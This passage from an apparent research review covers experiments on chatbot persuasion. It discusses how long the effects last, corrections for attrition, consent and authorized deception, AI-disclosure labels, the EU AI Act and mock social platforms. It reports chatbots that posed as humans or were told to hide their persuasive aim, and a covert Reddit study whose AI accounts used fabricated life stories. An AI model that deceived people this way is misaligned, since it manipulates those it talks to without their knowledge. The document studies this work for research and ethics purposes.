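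The one-month results may also differ less than they seem to. The chatbots of Chen, Kalla and colleagues moved opinion by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, of which 0.206 remained five weeks later. Allowing for the error in both figures, the retained share could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 76%. The low end of that range overlaps with the 36% to 42% retained for UK political issues and is not far above the one-third retained for presidential candidates.

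The same experiment included a three-minute video of a teacher describing undocumented students who could not afford college. Its effect fell from 0.349 to 0.196, so it lasted about as well as the chatbots' effect. Some of the chatbots claimed to be human and others identified themselves as AI. Five weeks later, their effects differed by 0.018 points, well within the margin of error, so claiming to be human did not visibly prolong the effect.

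### The two-month result for conspiracy beliefs

Costello and colleagues had 2,190 people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model argued against it with evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not weakened substantially two months later. This is the most durable result in the table, but also the one with a formal warning attached.

In 2026 the journal Science flagged problems with the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the article described, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent the journal a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. Science was still evaluating that analysis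 when it published the notice.

Other experiments also support the first-day effect. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan reports that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found that belief fell by about 13 points relative to a control group in a new sample. But their new experiments measured belief only on the day of the conversation, so the claim that the effect lasts two months still depends mainly on the data that *Science* flagged.

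### What was left after ten months

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited back everyone from their four experiments. For the three experiments on UK policies, 2,782 people rated the same statements again, usually about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

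The AI's lead over human persuaders was still detectable, at 1.5 points. It is less clear whether AI persuasion also fades more slowly. The AI kept 14% of its first-day effect and people kept 5%, but dividing the ends of the confidence intervals by the first-day effects gives a rough range of 3% to 26% for the AI and anything up to 26% for people. The simplest interpretation is that the AI started with a larger effect and lost it in much the same way. The researchers saw no sign that the AI's effect faded faster. They had thought it might, because long, rapid messages leave readers little time to think of objections, and attitudes that people adopt without much thought tend not to last as well.

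In the fourth experiment, participants had decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, they got a new £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had any detectable effect on this second donation. This matters less for AI fundraising than the decline in opinions does for AI campaigning, because the charity keeps the first donation even if the donor's enthusiasm disappears, while a campaign needs a change of opinion to last until people vote.

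### How missing participants distort the results

Every follow-up loses participants. About 66% returned in the study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 70% in Walter's and, going by the published totals, 69% in the three policy experiments of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. If people drop out for reasons unrelated to the chat, the main effect is a wider margin of error. The estimate becomes biased when the groups lose different kinds of people. For instance, people annoyed by the chatbot may ignore the second invitation, which would make their group look more persuaded than it was.

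Researchers can calculate how much dropout could have changed the result, a procedure called bounding. Suppose a study has ten people in each group. All ten people in the chatbot group return, with ratings of 30, 35, 40 and so on up to 75, an average of 52.5. Only eight people in the control group return, and their ratings average 45. The apparent effect is 7.5 points.

The chatbot group has two extra people who might have stayed away if they had been in the control group. Nobody can identify them, so the researchers try both extremes:

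- **Lower bound:** drop the two highest ratings, 70 and 75. The average falls to 47.5 and the effect to 2.5 points.
- **Upper bound:** drop the two lowest ratings, 30 and 35. The average rises to 57.5 and the effect to 12.5 points.

After accounting for attrition, the effect is therefore between 2.5 and 12.5 points, though this range doesn't account for chance. The method, known as Lee bounds, assumes that being in the chatbot group can make people more likely to return but never less likely. If it makes some people less likely to return and others more likely, the true effect could be outside the bounds.

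Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues needed this method even for the first day's results, because in two of their experiments people talking to human persuaders dropped out more often than people talking to the AI. The AI's lead stayed above zero at both bounds. At the follow-up, return rates in the AI and human groups did not differ, and the lead again stayed above zero at both bounds.

A cruder check is to assume that everyone who dropped out kept their original belief. In one experiment in *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of the people who had argued with the AI dropped out before rating their belief again, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Under this assumption, the effect fell only from about 13.1 points to 12.5.

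The same assumption matters far more when a third of the participants are missing. If the participants who dropped out of the study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues had kept none of their change, the later effect across everyone would be about 0.135 points instead of 0.206, and the retained share would be 37%. This is probably too pessimistic, since people skip surveys for many reasons unrelated to the topic. But equal return rates cannot rule it out, because two groups can lose the same share of people but different kinds of people.

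### Why the studies disagree

Some of the variation comes from how long researchers wait before measuring again. If people kept 40% of the change after one month and continued to lose it at the same rate, they would keep 16% after two months and almost none after ten. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues still found 14% after ten months. This suggests that people lose much of the change quickly and keep a small part of it for a long time, although the comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month studies used different models and issues.

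How long a change of mind lasts probably also depends on the subject. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* attributes the rapid fading of its effect to the way people form their feelings about the other party, which build up over years and are presumably reinforced every day by the media. A five-minute chat has to compete with that. Changes in opinion about Trump and Harris in an election year face the same problem. By contrast, few people get daily reminders of why they believed the moon landing was a hoax, and an explanation of how the flag stayed up is just as valid two months later.

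The evidence is mixed on whether changes of factual belief last while changes of values fade. The changed judgments of right and wrong held up for two weeks, though in a tiny sample. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told their AI to persuade with information, and participants heard dozens of factual claims, yet most of the change in their opinions faded within ten months. One possible reason is that a conspiracy theory is a single claim that evidence can refute, while an opinion on a policy depends on many considerations, and people may remember a fact but give it less weight over time.

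The result can also depend on which outcome is measured. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days but did not raise it. A survey that asks only which side of an issue people are on would miss this change, because a person can become less sure of a view without switching sides.

There is little sign that newer models produce longer-lasting effects. GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest model tested with a long follow-up, has the most durable result, but its study also covered the most distinctive topic. To separate the effect of the model from that of the topic, researchers would have to assign topics at random within one experiment, use the same model throughout and re-contact people at several intervals.

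### Demand effects in the second survey

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or by participants telling researchers what they want to hear (demand effects). *Just the Facts* makes a similar argument about the two-month result. The argument is reasonable, since few people would remember after ten months which position a chatbot had argued for.

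However, persistence shows only that the first effect was not entirely politeness. The AI's effect on views of UK policies fell by 11 points to 1.9, and a follow-up cannot distinguish people who went back to their old view from people who had never really left it. The remaining effect is also no larger than the two to three points that Mummolo and Peterson thought demand effects might add to an ordinary survey result. Most of that inflation has presumably gone after ten months, and politeness should matter even less to the comparison between AI and human persuaders.

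A second survey can also distort the results. Participants who recognize the question may repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent, which would make the change look more durable. They may also recall the chatbot's argument and work out what the study is testing. If the researchers debriefed them after the first session, they will answer the follow-up knowing the chatbot's purpose, which could make the change look less durable than it would be for someone who never found out.

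To keep participants from recognizing the follow-up survey, Walter disguised its connection to the first, a design called an obfuscated follow-up. In December 2024, 811 people had talked to a chatbot about Ukraine for up to six minutes. About a month later, Walter invited them to what looked like an unrelated study. It appeared on Prolific under a different researcher's account name, with a new header, layout and color scheme. It repeated the original question about Ukraine, on the same seven-point scale, among filler questions on other subjects. The chatbot had moved people toward the middle of the scale, and the difference from the control group was still statistically significant in the follow-up.

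Some participants may have recognized the disguised question despite its new colors, because they had spent several minutes debating Ukraine with a chatbot. Walter also gave the control group a chatbot instructed to validate people's opinions and leave them more confident. If that chatbot succeeded, part of the measured difference came from the control group's views hardening, so the lasting effect is not purely from persuasion.

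Disguised follow-ups also raise a question of consent, because participants agree to each survey without knowing that the researcher will connect their answers. Researchers could ask at the first session for permission to link the answers to later surveys, without saying which ones. This might make a few people suspicious of later questionnaires, but most would probably have forgotten the request by the time the follow-up arrived.

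## Withholding part of the truth with the participant's permission

Walter's disguised follow-up hid only the connection between two surveys. Experiments on AI persuasion often have to hide more, such as whether the participant is talking to a person or a machine, and whether that person or machine is trying to change their mind. People can agree to a study without knowing everything about it, but the Zurich team treated the need to hide things as a reason not to ask for consent at all.

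### Five degrees of openness

Suppose researchers are planning an online debate in which some participants will face an AI. Each row of the table gives a sentence that could appear in the consent form.

| Approach | What participants know | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Who the opponent is and what it is trying to do | "You will debate an AI that we have instructed to change your opinion." |
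| Incomplete disclosure | Nothing false, but something relevant is missing | "You will discuss a policy issue in an online chat." |
| Partial blinding | The possibilities, but not which one applies | "Your opponent will be either another participant or an AI. We will tell you which afterwards." |
| Authorized deception | That part of the description is false, but not which part | "We have deliberately misdescribed part of this study and will explain it at the end." |
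| Unauthorized deception | A falsehood, with no warning | "You will debate another participant." (The opponent is an AI.) |

Incomplete disclosure can still mislead. Someone told only that they will "discuss a policy issue in an online chat" may well assume their partner is human, and the researchers may be counting on that. The either-or sentence makes this mistake less likely. The table leaves out covert field tests because they have no consent form.

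### The case for authorized deception

Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, proposed that researchers tell people before they enroll that a study uses deception. He called this "second order consent". Participants can agree to be deceived without learning the specifics, which would spoil the deception.

Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, developed the idea for studies in which doctors give patients an inert treatment and describe it as a real one. They argue that deceiving people without warning denies them information they need to decide whether to take part, and may recruit some who would have refused. Debriefing them afterward can't undo this, just as paying damages doesn't undo an infringement of someone's rights. They also reject the comparison with white lies, which usually benefit the person who hears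 them, whereas researchers deceive participants for the benefit of science.

One model consent form tells participants that "the investigators have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study." It adds that an ethics committee has checked the description of the major risks and benefits, and that an investigator will explain the deception at the end. The committee must also agree that the study needs the deception and is valuable enough to justify it.

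The warning might discourage some people from taking part. Miller and colleagues reply that this would show those people don't wish to be deceived, which casts doubt on deceiving them without asking.

### Whether the warning changes the results

A warning about possible deception is useful to researchers only if participants still behave normally after reading it. Miller and colleagues describe two early tests, both on psychology students. In 1974, Holmes and Bennett told students to expect painful electric shocks that never came. Students who had read that psychologists occasionally use deception were as anxious as the others, and their pulse and breathing were no different. In 1986, Wiener and Erker gave 68 students transcripts of a rape trial, with either the true verdict or a false one. Warning half of them that they might be "purposefully misinformed" did not change how they assigned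 responsibility. But psychology students may expect deception anyway, so the unwarned groups may have been suspicious too.

Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tested the model wording itself on 40 adults, mostly students. Half of them, chosen at random, read it in the consent form and heard the experimenter repeat it. Everyone then tried a "new painkiller" that was really moisturizer, while a device heated their forearm. In the practice rounds, the experimenters secretly lowered the heat wherever they had applied the supposed painkiller, so that it seemed to work. In the last round they used the same heat for this cream and for an openly ordinary one:

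*placebo effect = pain rating with the ordinary cream − pain rating with the supposed painkiller*

The placebo effect averaged 1.05 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the warned group and 1.40 in the unwarned group. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.57). But its margin of error is about ±1.25 points, nearly as large as the placebo effect, so the warning could have halved the effect without the experiment detecting it.

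Gogtay, Kuyare and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test in a Mumbai hospital, reported in *A randomized, controlled, equivalence study of authorized versus non-authorized deception*. They enrolled 222 patients who needed a wisdom tooth removed. All got the same painkiller, labeled "expensive" for some and "inexpensive" for others. Half the patients read in the consent form that "you will be deceived in some way". Their median pain score was 2 out of 10, compared with 3 for the unwarned patients. Gogtay and colleagues call the two methods equivalent, but this overstates their evidence, because the medians differ by one point, the margin they had set for equivalence, and they report tests for a difference rather than for equivalence.

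The price label seemed to work only on patients who had been warned that a deception was coming, the opposite of what suspicion should produce. Among the warned patients, 12.5% of those with the "expensive" drug needed an additional painkiller, compared with 30.4% of those with the "inexpensive" one. Among the unwarned patients, the figures were 34.5% and 30%. This may be a fluke, since the label's effect differed between the two groups by about 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±23.

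These experiments suggest that a general warning does not ruin a study, but they are too small to rule out a moderate distortion. They also measured pain, and nobody seems to have run the same test on persuasion.

### Suspicion, refusal and vague consent

In the moisturizer experiment, 85% of the warned participants wondered what the researchers had misdescribed, but the warned group was hardly more likely than the unwarned group to doubt that the drug was real (9 out of 20, compared with 7). In a debate, the obvious first guess would be the opponent's identity.

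Hertwig and Ortmann's *Deception in Experiments* discusses the concern that deception makes participants suspicious and leads them to second-guess the researchers' intentions. People on paid panels take part in many studies, so someone who learns in a debriefing that their "human" opponent was a chatbot will presumably wonder whether the next opponent is one too.

If the people hardest to persuade were the most likely to refuse, the remaining sample would be too easy to persuade. Nobody declined the moisturizer study, and the only refusal in Mumbai came from the unwarned group, but neither study involved politics or AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to judge a description of a campaign contact, which came from either a person or a chatbot and aimed either to inform or to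 persuade. People thought worse of the contact when it was meant to persuade or came from an AI. But an AI partner made no clear difference to their willingness to take part, and persuasive intent lowered it only in the UK. Because the contacts were imagined and came from campaigns, the results are only a rough guide to who would refuse a paid study.

Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, accepts authorized deception in principle but objects that a warning about "certain aspects" of a study is too vague to count as informed consent. One remedy is to name the area in which deception may occur. Poker players, for example, accept bluffing about the cards in their hands but not an ace hidden in a sleeve. For a debate, the warning might read, "We may mislead you about your opponent, but not about your payment or what we do with your answers."

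That sentence tells participants where to look, so it gives away about as much as the either-or sentence in the table. Um also recommends either-or statements, calling them "disjunctive informing", because participants can decide whether they would accept each possibility and researchers never have to lie. Partial blinding is therefore better for most debates with an AI. Authorized deception is useful mainly when participants need to feel sure they are talking to a person, as targets of fake accounts usually do. Um concedes that perhaps neither remedy works for covert research.

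### Debates with a person or GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 debates with 900 consenting Americans. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, such as that students should have to wear uniforms. They then argued an assigned side for ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4, and rated the proposition again. The researchers asked them to concentrate on being persuasive rather than on working out whether their opponent was an AI. At the end, participants guessed whether they had debated a person or an AI, and then learned the answer.

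When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and party, it raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human debater. The researchers translate such odds into a more intuitive figure:

*share of debates won = odds ratio ÷ (1 + odds ratio) = 1.81 ÷ 2.81 ≈ 64%*

This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, leaving out ties. Without the personal facts, its 22% advantage in the odds could have been due to chance. The article originally reported that the facts made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim because of a calculation error, and the corrected p-value is 0.07.

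The blinding often failed. About three in four people who faced GPT-4 recognized it as an AI, although its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage. People who faced a human were right only 52% of the time, which is about chance. These results cast further doubt on the Zurich team's claim that its comments blended in, which the team could not test by asking people directly.

Participants who thought they had debated an AI moved toward their opponent's position more often than those who thought they had debated a person (37% higher odds). Salvi and colleagues note that causation could run in either direction. Conceding to a machine may be less embarrassing than conceding to a person, or participants may have assumed that an unusually good argument came from an AI. Adjusting for these beliefs lowered personalized GPT-4's advantage only from 81% to 70%.

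### What an AI label changes

To find out whether believing that a message came from an AI matters in itself, researchers have to control what participants learn about its source. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek that did this. Everyone read the same message opposing their own view on a policy, but the researchers told some that an AI wrote it and others that a person did. Attributing the message to an AI made people more receptive to it, more willing to share it and less hostile to the other side. Tormala's explanation is that people see AI as well informed, unbiased and not out to persuade them. However, the experiments measured openness rather than changes of opinion.

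Labeling the chatbot as an AI or a human makes little difference in conversations about conspiracy theories. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues worked even when people thought the AI was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that their chatbots worked despite being perceived as AI, not because of it.

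The most direct test on political issues is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They took 60 policy stances from the UK experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, choosing ones on which persuasion had worked well, and recruited 1,500 UK adults through Prolific. A chatbot based on GPT-5.6 argued for one stance with each participant, using the information strategy and under instructions to hide its aim. Only the disclosure varied:

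| Disclosure | Average shift toward the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| A card before the chat and a permanent banner, both identifying the partner as an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and its instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made practically no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the data could rule out a difference large enough to matter, which they had set in advance at 3.7 points. The estimated effect of the label was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well inside that limit.

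But even in the group without a label, 98–99% of participants realized that they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label. The experiment therefore shows that confirming what people already know changes little, but not what would have happened if they had believed the chatbot was a person. The conspiracy dialogues are better evidence on that point, as is the earlier experiment on benefits for undocumented immigrants, in which some chatbots claimed to be human with no visible gain in persuasion five weeks later.

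### What knowledge of intent changes

Disclosing the chatbot's aim halved the shift in opinion. The third group's card warned "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and gave the position it would argue for and the relevant part of its instructions, including the order to hide its goal. Compared with no disclosure, this reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2), and the estimates showed a reduction on all 60 issues.

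The participants who saw a label stayed engaged. They wrote slightly more messages than the group without one (3.4 compared with 3.0), reported arguing back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not clearly angrier. Between 6% and 8% of each group dropped out, with no significant difference between the groups, which is some reassurance about selective refusal.

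It is unclear which part of the card caused the resistance. The survey had introduced the chat to every group as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so everyone had some idea of the chatbot's purpose. Some of the resistance may have come from wariness after learning that the chatbot had been told to conceal its goal.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a similar result with a much vaguer warning. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling participants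 which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference.

The "half" is less certain than that interval suggests. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic or strategy and then averaged the percentages. The average reduction in points was 2.06, about a quarter of the average shift of 8.42 without a warning. But the chatbots nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, and extreme answers tend to drift toward the middle when people answer a second time. If some of the 8.42 points was drift, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

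People also resist when they suspect the chatbot of bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports experiments in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had first told people about its partisan bias.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the model received these measurements and adapted its tone to them. The researchers revealed this only after the second of four conversations, an example of incomplete disclosure. Before the disclosure, participants rated the adapting chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive than the non-adapting one on a seven-point scale. Afterwards, the difference was 0.33 points.

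This looks like a large effect of awareness, but everyone learned about the sensors at the same moment, so tiredness or practice could also explain the drop. The shift in participants' opinions did not clearly change after the disclosure. The researchers couldn't vary the order, because people can't forget what they have learned. They could have told a randomly chosen half about the sensors at the start and the rest at the end, though with 24 people the comparison would have been very imprecise.

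### How much awareness biases consented experiments

The effect of awareness depends on what participants know. Knowing that the partner is an AI seems to have little effect on persuasion, at least in a chat. In the UK experiment, the interval for the AI label allows a change of about 2 points either way, roughly a sixth of the 12.6-point persuasive effect. The direction is also unsettled, since thinking that the author was an AI made people more open in the experiments by Lu and colleagues.

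Knowing that the partner wants to persuade matters much more, and makes the measured effect too small. If disclosure removes a share *r* of the persuasion, then

*effect without disclosure = measured effect ÷ (1 − r)*

If *r* is between a quarter and a half, a study that discloses the chatbot's aim and measures an effect of 10 points would have measured 13 to 20 points without the disclosure. Lin and colleagues told their participants that the AI would try to persuade them, so their election results may be underestimates. The correction is crude because it assumes that a short introduction has the same effect as a prominent card quoting the chatbot's instructions. Chen, Kalla and Le found no consistent advantage for chatbots instructed to hide their aim, which suggests that milder forms of disclosure reduce persuasion less. Experiments that conceal the aim, like those of Hackenburg, Tappin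 and colleagues, should need little or no correction.

This is the opposite of a demand effect. The card revealed exactly which answer the chatbot was after, and people moved toward it less.

The finding does not strengthen the case for the Zurich experiment, though. Original posters on ChangeMyView already know that people reply in order to change their minds, so secrecy could not have removed any bias that this knowledge causes. The researchers hid that an AI was writing the comments and that the life stories in some of them were false. The experiments on labels suggest that knowing an AI wrote a message makes little difference to how persuasive it is. None of them tested how people react to learning that a supposed trauma counselor doesn't exist, but researchers could test this with consenting participants, using partial blinding or authorized deception. Researchers already conceal which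 accounts are AI on mock platforms, and the eight-week experiment concealed the aim of an everyday chatbot.

As in the research on demand effects, every participant knew they were in a study, so these experiments can't measure the effect of simply being observed.

### The EU duty to disclose an AI

Blinded studies in the European Union must also take account of the AI Act. Article 50(1), which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. People must be told by the time of their first interaction, so a debriefing afterwards is too late. Telling participants that they will talk to either a person or an AI probably falls short as well, since it informs them only of a possibility.

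Blinded studies therefore depend on the Act's research exemption. The text adopted in 2024 exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A debate platform that a university builds for one experiment seems to qualify, but using a commercial chatbot in a study does not make the chatbot exempt. Many experiments fall between these cases because they use a purpose-built website that passes messages to a commercial model. Research teams in that position would be wise to get legal advice. A separate exemption covers testing before a product's release but excludes tests in real-world conditions, so a company could not rely on it to try out a disguised chatbot on the public.

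Researchers who don't need to compare AI with human persuaders can comply with Article 50(1) by telling participants that they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that this label would hardly change what the researchers measure. It would also make their experiments more realistic tests of lawful campaigning, since a campaign's chatbot in the EU now has to identify itself too. Article 50(1) does not require the chatbot to disclose that it is trying to change someone's vote, which is the disclosure that halved its effect.

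## Simulated social media and recruited discussion forums

A private chat with an AI lacks the public setting of a ChangeMyView thread, but researchers can build a similar setting on a website or app that works like a social network. They close it to outsiders and fill it with recruited people, AI accounts or both. Every person there has agreed to be in a study, but they don't have to know which other accounts belong to people.

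### How a mock platform works

An early example is the Truman Platform, which DiFranzo and Bazarova presented in 2018. Each participant joins what looks like an ordinary social network, but scripted bots run all the other accounts. Hoes, Klüser and Gilardi (2026) note in *VIRENA* that this gives researchers strong control, because everyone sees the same content, but participants never interact with a real person. Scripted bots also can't respond to unexpected comments. *Attention* (2026) introduces a successor, Truman Agents, in which language models run the accounts. In a cyberbullying training exercise built on Truman Agents, the bully's account edits or deletes its posts only if the user's public reply meets certain criteria.

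Hoes and colleagues are developing a more general tool, VIRENA, at the University of Zurich, the university linked to the covert test. It copies the look of six services, including Reddit with its votes, post titles and nested comments. For each condition, researchers decide who is present, what each account is like and whether an AI account should write like a typical user or an obvious bot. They also set the posts, their order and starting vote counts, and the second at which each scripted reply arrives. AI accounts can reply after a fixed or random delay.

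The software records every comment, whether a person, an AI account or a script wrote it, and every vote, including withdrawn ones. It also logs clicks, the time spent on each post and when each participant saw each item. The Zurich team had no such log, so it couldn't tell whether an original poster had ignored a reply or never seen it. This was a serious gap because Reddit's filters had hidden more than half of the team's accounts.

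### Spark Social

Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues built a phone app called Spark Social for *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026). Two days before the 2024 US presidential election, they advertised on Prolific for people to "help test a new social media platform." In the main study, 2,282 American adults each spent 15 minutes in a feed about energy and climate. GPT-4 Turbo ran the six other accounts, including a vegan student, a fitness coach and a tax accountant who opposed climate measures. Every feed opened with the same posts, and more arrived after two, three and five minutes. The AI accounts also wrote new posts and replies during the session.

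The researchers tested whether design could make people more curious. The control group saw the usual "What's on your mind?" above the text box. A second group got instructions encouraging curiosity, and a third got those instructions plus a new prompt, "What are you curious about?", and a "Thought-provoking" button instead of "Like." The share of posts containing a question mark was 52% in the control group, 75% with the instructions and 79% with the redesigned app. But the changes made no clear difference to the share of comments with questions, or to how open-minded people rated themselves afterwards.

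Counting only the visible questions might have suggested that the app had made people more open-minded. Counting only deltas carries a similar risk, because people also award those in front of others.

The AI accounts wrote 126,318 posts and comments, about eleven times as many as the participants did. Neubrander and colleagues told the accounts to ask questions in all three conditions, which probably explains why half of the control group's posts contained a question. Such a feed is a good way to study one person surrounded by AI accounts, but it is less suited to studying ChangeMyView, where an AI reply competes with human ones.

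### Forums with several real people

Other researchers put several participants into the same discussion. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) divided 680 Americans into groups of five. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three topics: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. The discussions started from comments from real Reddit threads. Some groups had a writing aid based on GPT-4o, which was either a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts or ideas for starting a conversation. Participants did not know whether any comment they read came from an AI.

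All four aids made comments longer and led to more "dislike" reactions. Participants with the chat assistant or the conversation ideas also found other people's comments less informative than the control group did. People suspected about 14% of the other members of using AI in the control groups, and 38% to 44% when the aids were available. This suggests that people on a forum notice AI text more often than the silence of the Zurich team's targets implied, although these participants wrote with an aid for ten minutes, whereas the Zurich team posted the winner of a tournament among 16 drafts. Møller and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about basic income.

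*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) added an AI member to groups of four or five people who were discussing the use of AI in healthcare. The bot, "Alex", brought in arguments that nobody had yet made. In a second experiment, with 2,611 participants, some versions identified Alex as an AI, and the range of arguments still grew. The experiment shows how easily researchers can vary disclosure in a mock forum while keeping everything else the same.

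In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) ran a slower forum, where 221 American students discussed Thanksgiving memories in nine threads over four days in November 2026. Three threads had only human members, three also had ordinary AI agents, and three also had agents with made-up personas based on real Reddit users. After every two human comments, the software gave one agent a chance to reply. All the students had read in the consent form that AI agents might take part, but the agents' comments weren't labeled.

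The warning made students suspicious in every condition. Between 61% and 66% of the students in each condition thought that someone in their discussion was an AI, including 61% in the threads that had none. This is acceptable for comparing AI and human replies, because the same suspicion applied to both. But students may have been warier of all the replies than readers would be on a forum where nobody expects a bot.

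The agents also made the threads livelier. Without them, 63% of the students who posted got no reply, compared with 27% when ordinary agents were present and 21% with the persona agents. The students' own comments covered a wider range of ideas when AI was present, but this finding rests on three threads per condition. People in the same thread influence one another, so 221 people in nine threads provide less evidence than 221 people in separate chats. A standard correction is

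*effective sample = number of people ÷ [1 + (people per thread − 1) × ρ]*

where ρ is the share of the variation between people that comes from differences between threads. If ρ were 0.1, 221 people in threads of about 25 would be worth only about 65 independent people. A researcher who wants a realistic audience therefore needs many separate threads, and a much larger sample than a chat experiment does.

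### Persuasion over several days

Kumar and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to an influence campaign on a recruited forum, using a platform called DartPost. They recruited 225 people through Mechanical Turk and added 80 bot accounts. The bots were split among four campaigns, which promoted a wealth tax, an optional public health insurance plan, the safety of genetically modified food and the view that the US government had handled COVID-19 adequately. Participants agreed to spend at least 30 minutes a day on the platform for five days, and rated their position on all four topics at the end of each day. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the data.

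Five daily ratings could show whether opinions drift gradually or jump after one persuasive post. But La Gatta and colleagues use the experiment to study how well people spot bots, and its design would make persuasion hard to measure. All four campaigns ran at once among the same participants, so there was no bot-free group for comparison. Leaving a few randomly chosen topics without a campaign would have helped. Participants also earned bonuses for reporting bots correctly, so they read the feed more suspiciously than most people do.

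Only 86 of the 225 recruits took an active part, and 32 of them came every day. About 84% of the recruits were men, and 97% reported a bachelor's or master's degree. Long studies on mock platforms compete for attention with participants' real social networks, and those who stay may differ from those who leave.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) had a control group, which DartPost lacked. Participants could choose whom to follow, and in the treatment condition one of the accounts was an AI bot that argued for accurate beliefs. Participants moved toward the bot's position, followed it, and tended to follow people with similar views to the bot's. Afterwards, 51% of the treatment group reported having met a bot, compared with 22% of the control group, which had none. The bot was still influential, which fits the evidence from chats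 that an AI label makes little difference to persuasion.

### Consent to a forum with disguised accounts

In several of these studies, participants gave informed consent and then talked to accounts that were not what they seemed.

| Study | What participants knew | What the researchers hid |
|---|---|---|
| Neubrander and colleagues | AI had generated some of the content | Every other account was an AI |
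| Chakraborty and colleagues | AI agents might take part | Which accounts were AI, and whether their own thread had any |
| Møller and colleagues | They were in a study of online discussion | Whether AI had written any of the comments |

The consent form for Spark Social was accurate but misleading. It compared the app with "any other social media platform," where AI writes some of the content, and participants would have concluded that people wrote the rest. Neubrander and colleagues report that participants believed they were interacting with other users. A more candid form could have added that some or all of the other accounts might be AI, which would have revealed little more.

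Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) invented a Reddit thread for *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* They recruited Reddit users through Prolific and asked them to test a browser extension that adds an AI assistant to Reddit. After consenting, participants logged in and opened a page with a post about COVID-19 vaccines and three comments. The page looked live, but ChatGPT had written the post, comments and usernames, and the extension displayed them only on the participant's own screen. The researchers had also prepared the assistant's output in advance. Anything participants wrote was saved in the study's records and never posted to Reddit.

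The experiment tested trust in the assistant rather than persuasion. Among the 270 people whose data the researchers kept, showing three functions instead of one made the assistant seem more versatile, but did not clearly make it seem more intelligent or trustworthy. Researchers could easily use the same method to study persuasion. Reddit users who agreed to take part could read AI arguments on a page that looks like their own forum, and no one else would see the messages.

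At the end of the session, Mao and colleagues told participants that the thread was invented, what the experiment had varied and why they had hidden it. A debriefing after a persuasion forum would have to cover more. Participants would need to learn which accounts were AI, which other members were real, which personal stories were false and which factual claims were wrong. Someone who has confided in another member for two weeks will want to know whether that person existed. Researchers with a record of what each participant saw could correct the specific false claims that person had read. The researchers would have to wait until the forum closed, since one debriefed member could tell the rest, and would also have to contact people who had already left.

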